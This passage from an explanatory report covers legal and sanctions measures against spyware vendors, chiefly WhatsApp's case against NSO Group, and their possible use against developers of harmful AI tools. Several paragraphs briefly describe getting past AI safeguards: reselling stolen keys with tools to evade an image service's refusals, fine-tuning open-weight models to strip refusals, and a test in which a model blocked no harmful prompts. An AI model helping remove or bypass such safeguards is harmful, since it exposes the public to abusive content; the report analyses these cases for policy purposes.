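# Platform Lawsuits and Sanctions Against Developers of Harmful AI Systems

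## Spyware makers, abusive AI tools and the measures used against them

Since 2019 technology companies have sued makers of commercial spyware for attacking their services, and since 2021 the US government has put some of those makers on trade, financial and visa blacklists. Commercial spyware is software, sold mostly to governments, that secretly breaks into phones and reads what is on them. Companies and the government have used similar measures in cases involving AI. Microsoft has sued people who resold access to its AI service with stolen keys, Meta has sued the maker of an app that produces fake nude images, and the Commerce Department has blacklisted Chinese AI companies, some as early as October 2019. Spyware makers as a group have faced lawsuits and all three kinds of blacklist, so their record is useful evidence of how such measures can affect developers of harmful AI.

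### The spyware trade

The best-known spyware is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Once on a phone, it can read the data there and reportedly switch on the camera and microphone, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). Some attacks require the victim to click a link, while others require no action. In the 2019 attack on WhatsApp users, the code came with what looked like a video call, which the victim did not have to answer.

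Attacks of that quality usually depend on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a market study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Google count for 2023. Spyware vendors were behind half of the zero-day exploits that Google's researchers found that year, and 64 percent of those in mobile and browser software.

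Most buyers of commercial spyware are states. British officials estimated in 2023 that at least 80 of the world's 195 countries had bought it, according to Roberts and colleagues, who add that 14 of the 27 EU members had bought from NSO alone. By 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had raised the count to 100, according to SC Media's *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments*. Many states buy partly because they lack the staff to build such tools themselves, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* brief on middlemen. There is no sound figure for the trade's revenue. Roberts and colleagues traced the popular estimate of $12 billion a year to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source for it.

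NSO maintains that it licenses Pegasus only to governments, for fighting crime and terrorism, and some reported uses fit that description. According to *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, Pegasus was reportedly used by Mexican authorities in the hunt for the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, "El Chapo", and by European police against a child-abuse ring. But the note also covers the United Arab Emirates' use of Pegasus against the human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor, the Mexican government's use of it against journalists and lawyers, and the hacking of US embassy staff in Uganda.

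### Why the vendors and not their customers

Governments that commit such abuse are usually hard to sue or sanction. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act keeps most suits against foreign states out of US courts, and blacklisting a friendly country's police or spies damages relations with that country. Even action against the vendors caused diplomatic friction. When Washington blacklisted NSO in 2021, the State Department stressed that it was not acting against the countries where the blacklisted companies were based, but Israeli officials, who got less than an hour's notice, were reportedly furious.

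Export licensing by the vendor's home country could in principle have prevented abusive sales. Israel reviews NSO's sales, and its defence ministry promised in 2021 to revoke licences after human rights violations. Yet *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* cites a *New York Times* report that Israel had issued new licences for sales to Saudi Arabia after Pegasus's part in the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi came to light.

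That left the vendor, the company or person that makes or sells a tool. In the WhatsApp case, NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the sovereign states it worked for. In November 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected this argument, holding that a company outside the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act's definition of a foreign state cannot claim sovereign immunity.

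In December 2024 the trial judge found that NSO itself installed Pegasus and extracted the data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*. NSO had long insisted that its customers alone controlled the software.

Another reason to target vendors is that there are fewer of them than buyers. Roberts and colleagues counted 49 vendors and at least 80 buying countries, so an action that cripples one vendor may cut off several governments' supply. The count depends on who is included, though. In *Mythical Beasts*, Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) update it to include investors, suppliers, holding companies and individuals as well as vendors, and reach 561 entities in 46 countries. They also identify ten resellers and brokers in Mexico alone, which appear to have sold Pegasus to government buyers under misleading contracts that hid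 both the product and NSO's part in the sale.

### Four measures

A platform suit is a civil lawsuit by a technology company against someone who misused its service or systems. It usually relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which bans unauthorized access to computers and lets those harmed sue. WhatsApp sued NSO under the CFAA and a California hacking statute, and for breach of contract.

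The government imposes the other three measures. Nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List without a licence. The Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List covers people and firms whose assets are frozen and with whom Americans may not deal. A visa ban is a State Department decision to refuse named people, or a class of people, entry to the United States.

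| Measure | Who decides | On what standard | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suit | A federal judge or jury, once a company sues | For liability, more likely than not; for contempt of court, clear and convincing evidence | Money, and under an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) the freedom to go near the plaintiff's service |
| Entity List | A committee of Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes Treasury | Reasonable belief that the party has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign policy | Supplies that fall under US export controls |
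| SDN List | The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control | Reason to believe that the party meets the terms of a sanctions order or law | Assets within US jurisdiction, and all business with Americans |
| Visa ban | The Secretary of State | Reasonable ground to believe that the person's entry could seriously harm US foreign policy | Entry to the United States, and any visa already held |

The government can thus act on a belief, without a trial, and sometimes before any harm has happened. *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, says the Entity List can include anyone who poses "a significant risk" of becoming involved in activities against US interests. A company that sues has to show its evidence, and this can stop it from enforcing a ruling it has already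 won. In October 2026 Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt for new attacks on WhatsApp users because WhatsApp, afraid of revealing how it detects spyware, had given the court too little detail, according to Smalley (2026) in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*.

The measures also differ in what they restrict. The Commerce Department required a licence to supply NSO with any item under US export control, allowed no exceptions and announced that it would presume that applications should be denied. This cuts off supplies but not funding. Graham and colleagues point out that the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, another Israeli spyware vendor, in early 2025, more than three years after Candiru was added to the Entity List. An SDN listing would have made that deal illegal.

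Of these measures, sanctions also come closest to covering developers who attack nobody themselves. SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned Yegeniy Silayev in July 2026 because ransomware gangs used the "cryptors" he sold, which are tools that disguise malware from security systems.

A visa ban is the lightest of the four measures. In September 2026 the State Department imposed one on 32 people, most of them affiliated with the Prince Group, a criminal organization that runs online scams, and revoked any valid visas they held, according to the notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *September 21, 2026* (2026). Without a financial sanction, a visa ban has little effect on someone who never planned to visit the United States.

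### Four kinds of AI developer

Spyware usually has an identifiable maker, whereas with AI one company may train a model, a second person alter it and a third sell an app built on it. A developer's ability to stop misuse depends largely on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet through an account or key, so the provider can watch for abuse and shut accounts. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data to change what the model does. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the original developer trained in.

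Some abusers break into a hosted model or resell access to it. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer keys to reach the company's Azure OpenAI service, then sold others access along with tools for making images the service was meant to refuse. This case most closely resembles WhatsApp's, because in both the defendants entered a company's computers without permission and left traces there.

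A company can sell an abusive app without breaking into anyone else's computers, but it still needs advertising and a way to take payment, so the businesses that provide these services have leverage over it. In June 2025, for example, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a "nudify" app that uses AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images, over the ads it kept placing on Facebook and Instagram.

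People who fine-tune open-weight models and publish the result need much less. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open-weight language model GPT-J on years of posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. He used the new model to run bots that posted on the board, and he put the weights online for anyone to download. Kilcher treated it as a prank, and the site that hosted the files soon blocked the downloads. The same method can be used for worse purposes. WormGPT, which its seller advertised to criminals in 2023 as trained on malware data, was also based on GPT-J. Once people have copies of such a model, no provider can switch them off.

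Developers that sell or give away models for ordinary use but do little to prevent harmful use are the hardest to classify. The usual example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 soon after its release, and it blocked none of them. Publishing a model that answers such prompts is not unauthorized access to anyone's computer, so the CFAA is of little use against these developers.

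The US could add DeepSeek to the Entity List on national security or foreign policy grounds. An interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

The question, then, is which measure can reach which of these developers, and what it costs them when it does.

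### How far spyware is a guide

Spyware is an imperfect comparison for abusive AI tools. Internal NSO documents that leaked in 2016 put the price of spying on ten iPhones at $650,000, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. A business with prices like that has staff, investors, long contracts and a reputation, all of which a lawsuit or a blacklist can damage. Its customers are states, which other states can lobby and which may not want to be seen buying from a blacklisted supplier. A person who fine-tunes an image model at home has none of these things. That person may be anonymous, may charge nothing, and has thousands of potential imitators, whereas Roberts and colleagues found 49 spyware vendors in three decades of records.

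The spyware trade may be becoming more like the trade in abusive AI tools. Michael Casey, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told Breaking Defense (2025) that there were "dozens" of companies like NSO and that criminal and ransomware groups could now get such tools too. If he is right, the spyware trade is moving towards cheap products and private buyers, and measures designed around a few large vendors will fit it less well than they did in 2021.

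### Timeline

The main events up to early December 2026 were these:

- October 2019: The Commerce Department adds several Chinese AI companies, among them SenseTime and Megvii, to the Entity List.
- 29 October 2019: WhatsApp and its parent Facebook, now Meta, sue NSO Group in a California federal court over an attack on about 1,400 devices.
- 3 November 2021: The Commerce Department puts NSO, Candiru and two suppliers of hacking tools on the Entity List.
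- 8 November 2021: The Ninth Circuit rejects NSO's claim to sovereign immunity.
- 23 November 2021: Apple sues NSO.
- July 2023: Four companies of the Intellexa group, which sells the Predator spyware, join the Entity List.
- February 2024: The State Department announces a visa-ban policy for people involved in the misuse of spyware.
- March 2024: The Treasury puts Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several of its companies on the SDN List.
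- September 2024: Apple drops its suit, saying that to go on would risk exposing vital security information.
- December 2024: Microsoft sues the network it later calls Storm-2139.
- 20 December 2024: Judge Hamilton rules that NSO broke federal and state hacking laws.
- January 2025: The Commerce Department adds Zhipu, a Chinese developer of AI models, to the Entity List.
- May 2025: A jury awards WhatsApp about $168 million, the first US jury verdict against a spyware company according to its lawyers at Davis Polk.
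- June 2025: Meta sues the maker of CrushAI.
- October 2025: Hamilton bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp and cuts the punitive damages to $4 million, as reported by Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*.
- December 2025: The Treasury takes three people linked to Intellexa off the SDN List.
- 8 June 2026: Meta says it is asking the court to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).
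- June 2026: News emerges that the administration has held back the listing of DeepSeek.
- 16 October 2026: Hamilton refuses to hold NSO in contempt.

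## How WhatsApp won its case against NSO Group

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 and won an injunction in October 2025. Much of the time in between went to preliminary disputes over whether an American court could hear the case and what evidence NSO had to hand over. Judge Phyllis Hamilton then decided the hacking claims without a trial.

### The attack and the complaint

NSO could not break WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. It targeted the phones instead, where messages are readable. According to WhatsApp's complaint (2019), from January 2018 people working for NSO opened WhatsApp accounts with phone numbers from Cyprus, Israel, Brazil, Indonesia, Sweden and the Netherlands, and rented servers from several companies, including Amazon. WhatsApp also said they reverse-engineered its app to learn how it exchanges data with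 WhatsApp's servers, then wrote a program that imitated the app.

Between about 29 April and 10 May 2019, this program placed calls to some 1,400 phones. WhatsApp's signaling servers, which set up calls, delivered malicious code disguised as ordinary call settings to the phone's memory. More data, sent through the relay servers that carry the content of calls, then activated the code, and the phone contacted a server under NSO's control and downloaded the spyware.

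WhatsApp detected the attack in May and had closed the flaw by about 13 May, when the flaw became public. An NSO employee complained, "You just closed our biggest remote for cellular." The targeted phones were in 20 countries, and WhatsApp said 100 of their owners were members of civil society, according to DW's *Whatsapp sues Israeli company over 'phone hacking'* (2019). Victims of Pegasus had already sued NSO, but no technology company had, according to Lawfare's *Summary*.

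WhatsApp and Facebook asked for damages and an injunction on four legal grounds, against both NSO and its parent company, Q Cyber.

| Claim | What WhatsApp had to show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | NSO intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do, and so obtained information; or did so with intent to defraud and gained something of value. Also a loss of at least $5,000 in a year | Won, December 2024 |
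| California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act | Much the same, with the unlawful access taking place in California | Won, December 2024 |
| Breach of contract | A contract, WhatsApp's own performance of it, a breach by NSO, and resulting damage | Won, December 2024 |
| Trespass to chattels | Intentional, unauthorized interference with WhatsApp's property that did harm | Dismissed, July 2020 |

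Trespass to chattels is an old claim for meddling with someone else's movable property. Since *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California courts have required that the meddling damage a computer system or impair how it works. That standard was hard for WhatsApp to meet because its servers handled the malicious calls like any others. Hamilton dismissed the claim at NSO's request, Courthouse News reported, and WhatsApp never filed an amended version. In the same ruling, she kept the main claims alive by accepting that money spent on finding and fixing the problem counts as a loss under the hacking law. Her reasoning was also an early sign of how small the damages would be.

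### Immunity for a government contractor

NSO first argued that it shared its government customers' immunity. It said that those customers had used Pegasus for official work, fighting terrorism and serious crime, and that it had acted as their agent. If the argument had succeeded, every vendor that sells only to governments could have used it.

In July 2020, Judge Hamilton of the Northern District of California rejected NSO's immunity claim in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*. She applied a test that courts use for officials and agents of foreign states, which requires that the defendant was an agent of the state, that it acted in an official capacity, and that the suit would in effect enforce a rule of law against the state itself. WhatsApp did not seriously contest the first two conditions. NSO failed the third because no government would have to pay the damages and the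 court could word an injunction to leave governments out.

NSO also cited a 2000 decision in which the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, gave immunity to an American firm that had provided security for a Saudi entourage. Hamilton read that decision as protecting only American companies. Her approach depended heavily on the facts, so a vendor whose government client had promised to pay any court judgment against it might have had a better argument.

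NSO could appeal before trial because immunity protects a defendant from being sued at all, but it lost again in the Ninth Circuit on 8 November 2021. Forrest (2021) wrote for a three-judge panel in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* that a company can claim foreign sovereign immunity only under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. That act covers states and their "agencies and instrumentalities", meaning bodies that are organs of a state or mostly owned by one. NSO did not claim to be either.

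NSO relied on *Samantar v. Yousuf*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision which held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not govern individual foreign officials. Officials can therefore still claim immunity under older, judge-made rules, and NSO sought protection under the same rules. Judge Forrest rejected this argument because Congress had left individuals out of the act but had dealt with companies in detail, so a company outside the act's definition of a foreign state has no immunity. Since the act denies even states immunity for commercial activity, NSO's reading could have given a private seller more protection than the government it sold to. Forrest also noted that there was no documented case of the State Department recommending this kind of immunity for a foreign private corporation.

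After this ruling, what customers did with the product, or why, no longer matters to immunity in the Ninth Circuit. The law is less settled in other circuits. Earlier in 2021, the federal appeals court in Washington had assumed without explanation that private entities could still invoke the judge-made rules, and the Fourth Circuit's decision for the American contractor still stood. In April 2022, NSO Group (2022) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether private agents of foreign governments can ever claim immunity outside the act. The Court refused to hear the case, according to MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules*. A vendor sued in another circuit could therefore try the argument again.

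### Forty-three transmissions through California

An American court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant. WhatsApp tried to establish it through its own terms of service, in which users agree to submit to the courts of California. In 2020 Hamilton found that the clause covered "any Claim you have with us", which meant claims by users against WhatsApp and not claims by WhatsApp against users, so WhatsApp lost its simplest route to jurisdiction.

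The harder route was to show that NSO had aimed its conduct at California. Under the Supreme Court's test from *Calder v. Jones*, the defendant must have committed an intentional act, expressly aimed it at the state, and caused harm that it knew would probably occur there. Knowing that WhatsApp was a Californian company did not meet this test. Nor did allegedly renting a server in California, because the hosting firm chose where to put its machines and the machines were not the target.

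Hamilton treated WhatsApp's own servers differently. She likened sending them malicious code to breaking and entering, which happens where the building stands. NSO objected that WhatsApp would have had the same claims if the servers had been in Cleveland, Paris or Timbuktu.

By 2024 the evidence for jurisdiction in California looked weaker than the complaint had suggested. NSO said that none of the signaling servers and only some of the relay servers were in California, and that WhatsApp's system, not NSO, chose the server for each call. The record did show that Pegasus code had passed through California relay servers 43 times in May 2019. In her liability ruling of 20 December 2024, *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), Judge Hamilton of the Northern District of California found that this supported jurisdiction. She also based the finding on NSO's conduct during the lawsuit.

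### The source code NSO kept in Israel

In an American civil case, each side must hand over relevant evidence, a process called discovery. NSO asked the court to excuse it from most of this, arguing that Israeli law forbade disclosure. Hamilton refused in November 2023, according to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, an account by WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk. She weighed the foreign restrictions against the needs of the case and held that NSO still had to produce material that was specific and important enough to the claims.

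NSO then offered only the code that installs Pegasus. In February 2024 Hamilton ordered NSO to show how the whole program worked, since the complaint also concerned the data that Pegasus took from phones. NSO argued that this order did not cover source code because she had never used the word "granted", so she issued another order saying that source code was covered. NSO eventually produced code from a single Amazon server, which only Israeli citizens could view, and only in Israel. It suggested that WhatsApp hire Israeli lawyers or ask the Israeli government for an export licence.

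Hamilton found that NSO had repeatedly disobeyed her orders. She thought a default judgment, which the rules allowed, might be reasonable, but she preferred a milder sanction. Where the missing code left a gap in WhatsApp's proof, she would treat the fact as established against NSO. Because NSO had withheld the code that would show how its program chose servers, she treated it as established that NSO had used the California servers on purpose. That supported jurisdiction and met the California statute's requirement of access within the state.

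The sanction against NSO for hiding its code contributed to its loss, mainly on jurisdiction, which NSO could otherwise have challenged on appeal with some hope of success. But Hamilton did not rely on the sanction in her reasoning on the federal hacking claim, which she based on facts about the attack that NSO did not dispute.

### Why NSO was liable

NSO was authorized to access WhatsApp's servers, since anyone with an account may send messages through them. Hamilton had held in 2020 that this was true even when the messages contained spyware. WhatsApp therefore had to show that NSO exceeded its authorized access, which the CFAA defines as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the user has no right to obtain or alter.

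NSO had a serious counterargument. The definition covers information "in the computer" that the person accessed. NSO had accessed WhatsApp's servers, but the messages and photographs that Pegasus collected came from the targets' phones. WhatsApp relied on a different passage, which covers information from "any protected computer". Neither side could cite a precedent that settled the question, and Hamilton decided that she did not need to resolve it.

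The judge based her ruling on how NSO collected information about each phone. Before Pegasus could install itself, NSO's imitation app had to learn the phone's exact operating system and memory layout, which it did by exchanging messages with the phone through WhatsApp's servers. Ordinary WhatsApp users cannot get this information, so she found that NSO had used its access to the servers to obtain something it had no right to. As evidence of intent, she cited NSO's redesign of Pegasus to avoid detection after WhatsApp first fixed the flaw.

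WhatsApp won on narrow grounds, which leave open whether a vendor breaks the federal law if it uses a platform's servers only to deliver spyware and learns nothing through them.

NSO's other main argument was that its customers operated Pegasus, so any "obtaining" was their doing. Hamilton rejected this briefly, holding that the CFAA's provision against conspiring to commit its offences was a complete answer to the argument. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary is that she found NSO itself had installed Pegasus and extracted the data, but her liability ruling did not require that finding. She did write in 2025 that the evidence showed NSO using its modified app to install the software on phones.

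The conspiracy reasoning is probably the part of the ruling most useful against other toolmakers. Under it, a company that builds a tool for getting into a particular service, sells it for that use and supports its customers while they use it can be liable alongside them. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a developer who publishes an AI model for anyone to download, because the developer may have no agreement with the people who later misuse it.

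The contract claim was simpler. WhatsApp's terms forbid users to reverse-engineer the app, send harmful code, collect information about other users without authorization, or use the service for illegal purposes. NSO argued that there was no evidence it had ever accepted those terms, although it had acknowledged in 2020, while disputing jurisdiction, that it had. Hamilton noted that nobody can open an account without accepting them, and that NSO had refused to disclose information about the phones used to open its accounts. NSO also suggested that it might have reverse-engineered the app before accepting the terms. Hamilton replied that NSO would have needed the app first, and had offered no plausible way of getting it without accepting them.

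For a platform, such terms are useful because they forbid preparatory steps, like reverse engineering, that the CFAA does not expressly cover.

### From $167 million to $4 million

The jury had only to decide the damages. It began work on 28 April 2025 and returned its verdict on 6 May, awarding WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory damages, the full amount requested, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages.

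The compensatory damages covered what WhatsApp spent investigating and repairing the attack. They were small because WhatsApp had found and closed the flaw within weeks, and because they excluded the larger harms. Judge Hamilton treated damage to WhatsApp's reputation as outside the case, and WhatsApp could not claim damages for the injury to the 1,400 people whose phones NSO attacked. Hamilton also kept the jury from hearing that some of those people were journalists or activists.

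The punitive damages were awarded under California law, since the CFAA allows private plaintiffs only compensation and court orders. The California statute allows punitive damages where the defendant acted wilfully and with malice, oppression or fraud, and the jury found that NSO had. Nearly all the money therefore depended on the California claim, which required access to a computer in the state.

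The punitive award was about 376 times the compensatory damages, and NSO asked Hamilton to reduce it. The Supreme Court has held that the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids grossly excessive punitive damages. Judges must consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties apply in similar cases. In *Riley v. Volkswagen* (2022), the Ninth Circuit set three bands for comparing the award with the harm. Hamilton applied them in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (N.D. Cal. 2025).

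| Economic harm and conduct | Highest ratio of punitive to compensatory damages | Limit in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Significant harm, conduct not particularly egregious | 4 to 1 | $1,778,876 |
| Significant harm, more egregious conduct | 9 to 1 | $4,002,471 |
| Insignificant harm, particularly egregious conduct | Can go higher | No fixed sum |

NSO argued for the lowest band, and SecurityWeek (2025) reported NSO's proposed ceiling as $1.77 million. WhatsApp argued that $444,719 was insignificant to a company of its size, which would have made the highest band possible. Hamilton was inclined to agree, though she acknowledged that no Ninth Circuit ruling allowed her to consider the parties' wealth. The argument failed anyway because the highest band also requires particularly egregious conduct, and she wrote that courts had seen too few cases of unlawful surveillance "in the smartphone era"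 for her to find that. She added that a shared view of such conduct might still emerge.

That put the case in the middle band. Because NSO's intrusions were repeated, deliberate and covert, and because it had designed around WhatsApp's fixes, she set the award at the top of that band:

- 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471 in punitive damages
- $4,002,471 + $444,719 = $4,447,190 in total

WhatsApp could have refused the reduction and had a new trial on punitive damages, but the same ceiling would have applied. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, which is exactly the reduced total.

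At NSO's 2016 list price of $650,000 for ten iPhones, that judgment equals the fee for spying on fewer than 70 phones. The same formula would tie other vendors' penalties to what the platform spent cleaning up. An efficient security team would therefore lower the penalty, and neither the vendor's revenue nor the suffering of its targets would raise it. To win a sum large enough to deter vendors, a platform must either persuade a court that the conduct was particularly egregious or prove a larger loss of its own.

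### The injunction

WhatsApp told the court that its most important purpose was to protect its servers and users, and it had much more success with that than with winning money. A court will issue a permanent injunction only if the plaintiff has suffered an injury that cannot be undone and that money cannot adequately repair, the balance of hardships favours the plaintiff, and the order does not harm the public interest.

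NSO said it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus and that collecting WhatsApp messages in other ways was legal and harmless, but it did not deny that it still collected them. Hamilton objected that NSO would not explain how, which left WhatsApp to work out whether its servers were involved. She also took a broader view of the injury than at the liability stage. She reasoned that privacy is part of what WhatsApp sells, so anyone who defeats its encryption damages its business, even by taking the messages from a phone. If that reasoning survives on appeal, a company that promises its users security may be able to get an injunction over harm outside its systems.

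NSO's executives had given the judge evidence that the threat continued. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified in August 2024 that the company had ways of installing Pegasus "today". Its head of research, Tamir Gazneli, answered "this is our business" when asked whether NSO still put effort into getting around WhatsApp's security.

NSO also warned that an injunction "would put NSO's entire enterprise at risk" and "force NSO out of business". Hamilton took this as further evidence that NSO might continue, since a company that depends on reading WhatsApp messages has a strong incentive to keep doing so. She gave the hardship little weight because WhatsApp is entitled to block any user it chooses, especially one that a court has already found liable.

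On the public interest, NSO called Joshua Minkler, who had experience with criminal investigations in Indiana, to testify that encryption hinders the police. He conceded that he had never seen Pegasus used and knew of its successes only from public sources such as newspaper articles. Hamilton declined to consider either side's press reports about Pegasus being used to catch terrorists or spy on journalists. She found no evidence that anyone had used Pegasus for law enforcement inside the United States, and noted that NSO was on the Entity List.

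Hamilton reviewed WhatsApp's proposed injunction line by line. She approved bans on reverse-engineering or decompiling WhatsApp's code and on creating new WhatsApp accounts. Opening an account is legal in itself, but NSO had used accounts to prepare its attacks. She also approved an order to delete and destroy code related to WhatsApp. She asked WhatsApp for clearer wording in the bans on technology that uses or imitates WhatsApp and on collecting data from it, partly because it was unclear whether the draft covered data taken from users' phones. She rejected a ban on sending harmful code as vague, and a ban on illegal uses as circular because it only required NSO to obey the law.

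She also narrowed the order in ways that favoured NSO. The order protects WhatsApp but not Facebook, Instagram or Meta's other services, because the evidence had concerned WhatsApp alone. It does not bind the foreign governments that buy Pegasus, which were never parties to the case. NSO does not have to certify its compliance, so WhatsApp has to discover any breach itself. This became the difficulty in WhatsApp's 2026 contempt motion.

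NSO's spokesman, Gil Lainer, welcomed the exemption for customers and said they would continue using the technology, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The exemption may be less useful than he implied, because the injunction binds NSO, and customers depend on NSO for new ways into phones whenever the old ones are closed. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, called the order a huge competitive disadvantage for NSO.

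Lainer did not say whether the narrower order would still put NSO out of business. The company appealed. Hamilton refused in December 2025 to suspend the injunction during the appeal, and the parties were still filing briefs in May 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

### The victims' own suits

Some of the people NSO's customers allegedly spied on have also sued, with far less success. Hamilton reviewed three of their cases in 2024, when NSO cited them as reasons to dismiss WhatsApp's. In October 2023, a federal court in Virginia had dismissed a suit by Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered journalist, finding that she, an Egyptian citizen, had not adequately alleged that she was in Virginia when the attacks happened. Another judge in Hamilton's district dismissed a case brought by a Dutch citizen born in Italy who had been living in the Caribbean.

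Journalists and other staff of *El Faro*, a digital newspaper in El Salvador, brought the third case, *Dada v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, in the Northern District of California. Judge James Donato dismissed it in March 2024 under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge turn away a case that belongs more naturally in another country's courts. He described the heart of the dispute as "entirely foreign" because it involved Israeli software used against Salvadoran journalists who worked mainly in El Salvador and covered Salvadoran news.

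Hamilton thought the key difference was where the plaintiffs came from. WhatsApp and Facebook were American companies based in her district, which NSO did not dispute. They also had legal claims that a victim lacks, because the terms of service were a contract with WhatsApp and the servers belonged to WhatsApp.

WhatsApp also had better evidence than individual victims usually have. Its engineers caught the attack as it happened, and its records could show code passing through particular machines. A victim usually has only a phone, infected by software designed to leave no trace, and may never learn of the attack. Villegas Bravo (2025), in *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*, points out that nobody has to notify victims and that specialists need weeks to reconstruct an infection. Few individuals could have paid for a six-year lawsuit against an opponent that resisted discovery throughout.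 The victims get no money from WhatsApp's win, because the judgment covers only the company's own losses and the punitive damages tied to them.

Villegas Bravo, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the WhatsApp case has undermined NSO's claim that it cannot fairly defend itself in the United States. WhatsApp's lawyers questioned NSO's witnesses under oath before the trial, and some of them then testified in California. One point in NSO's favour is that its source code never left Israel in a form that WhatsApp's American lawyers could use. But NSO caused much of that problem, and it would be odd if a company could get lawsuits dismissed by making its evidence hard to reach.

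The *El Faro* journalists appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported them. Villegas Bravo reported that the judges at the hearing seemed sympathetic to the argument that an attack through American infrastructure gives American courts an interest in the case. They had not ruled by the time of her report in May 2025.

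## Secret evidence and enforcement after a judgment

WhatsApp can enforce its injunction against NSO only if it notices a breach and can prove it. To prove an attack, a platform has to explain how it detected the attack and why it blames the defendant, and a spyware maker that reads the explanation learns which traces to hide next time. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 largely because of this problem, and WhatsApp lost its contempt motion in 2026 for the same reason.

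The problem was milder when WhatsApp first sued. It had closed the flaw months earlier, so describing the attack revealed little that still protected anyone. NSO still sought details of the investigation, asking to question a researcher at Citizen Lab, which had helped WhatsApp identify victims, and to see the two organizations' correspondence from before the suit. Hamilton refused both requests in the summer of 2024, according to The Record's *Judge says maker of Pegasus spyware does not need to provide sought-after ...*.

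### Apple's suit against NSO

Apple sued NSO on 23 November 2021, in the same federal district where WhatsApp had sued. Its case concerned FORCEDENTRY, an exploit that installed Pegasus through Apple's messaging service without any action by the phone's owner. When Apple (2021) announced the suit, its head of software engineering, Craig Federighi, complained that companies like NSO spent millions of dollars on surveillance technology "without effective accountability".

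Both sides asked Judge James Donato to pause Apple's case while the Supreme Court considered NSO's immunity argument in the WhatsApp case, and Apple's case did not resume until February 2023. NSO then argued that the dispute belonged in another country's courts. Donato rejected this argument in January 2024, writing that the purpose of the CFAA "fits Apple's allegations to a T" (The Hacker News, 2024). Two months later he accepted a similar argument against the *El Faro* journalists.

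By September 2024 Apple had sent NSO one set of document requests and one set of written questions, and the trial was more than a year away. On 13 September, Apple (2024) asked Donato for permission to drop the case. It said it still believed in its claims but that circumstances had changed since 2021.

Apple was mainly concerned about its threat intelligence, meaning what it knows about attackers and how it detects them. It had learned much more since 2021 and was using that knowledge to protect every user. Sharing it outside the company would put it at risk "even under the most stringent controls", because spyware companies that were not part of the case would also try to steal it.

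Apple also expected less from winning. In 2021 a judgment against NSO could have removed a large part of the threat to iPhone users, but by 2024 other vendors, which the judgment would not bind, had taken some of NSO's place. Apple doubted that it would get the evidence it needed from NSO, and it might have disclosed its own secrets and received little in return.

### The seized documents

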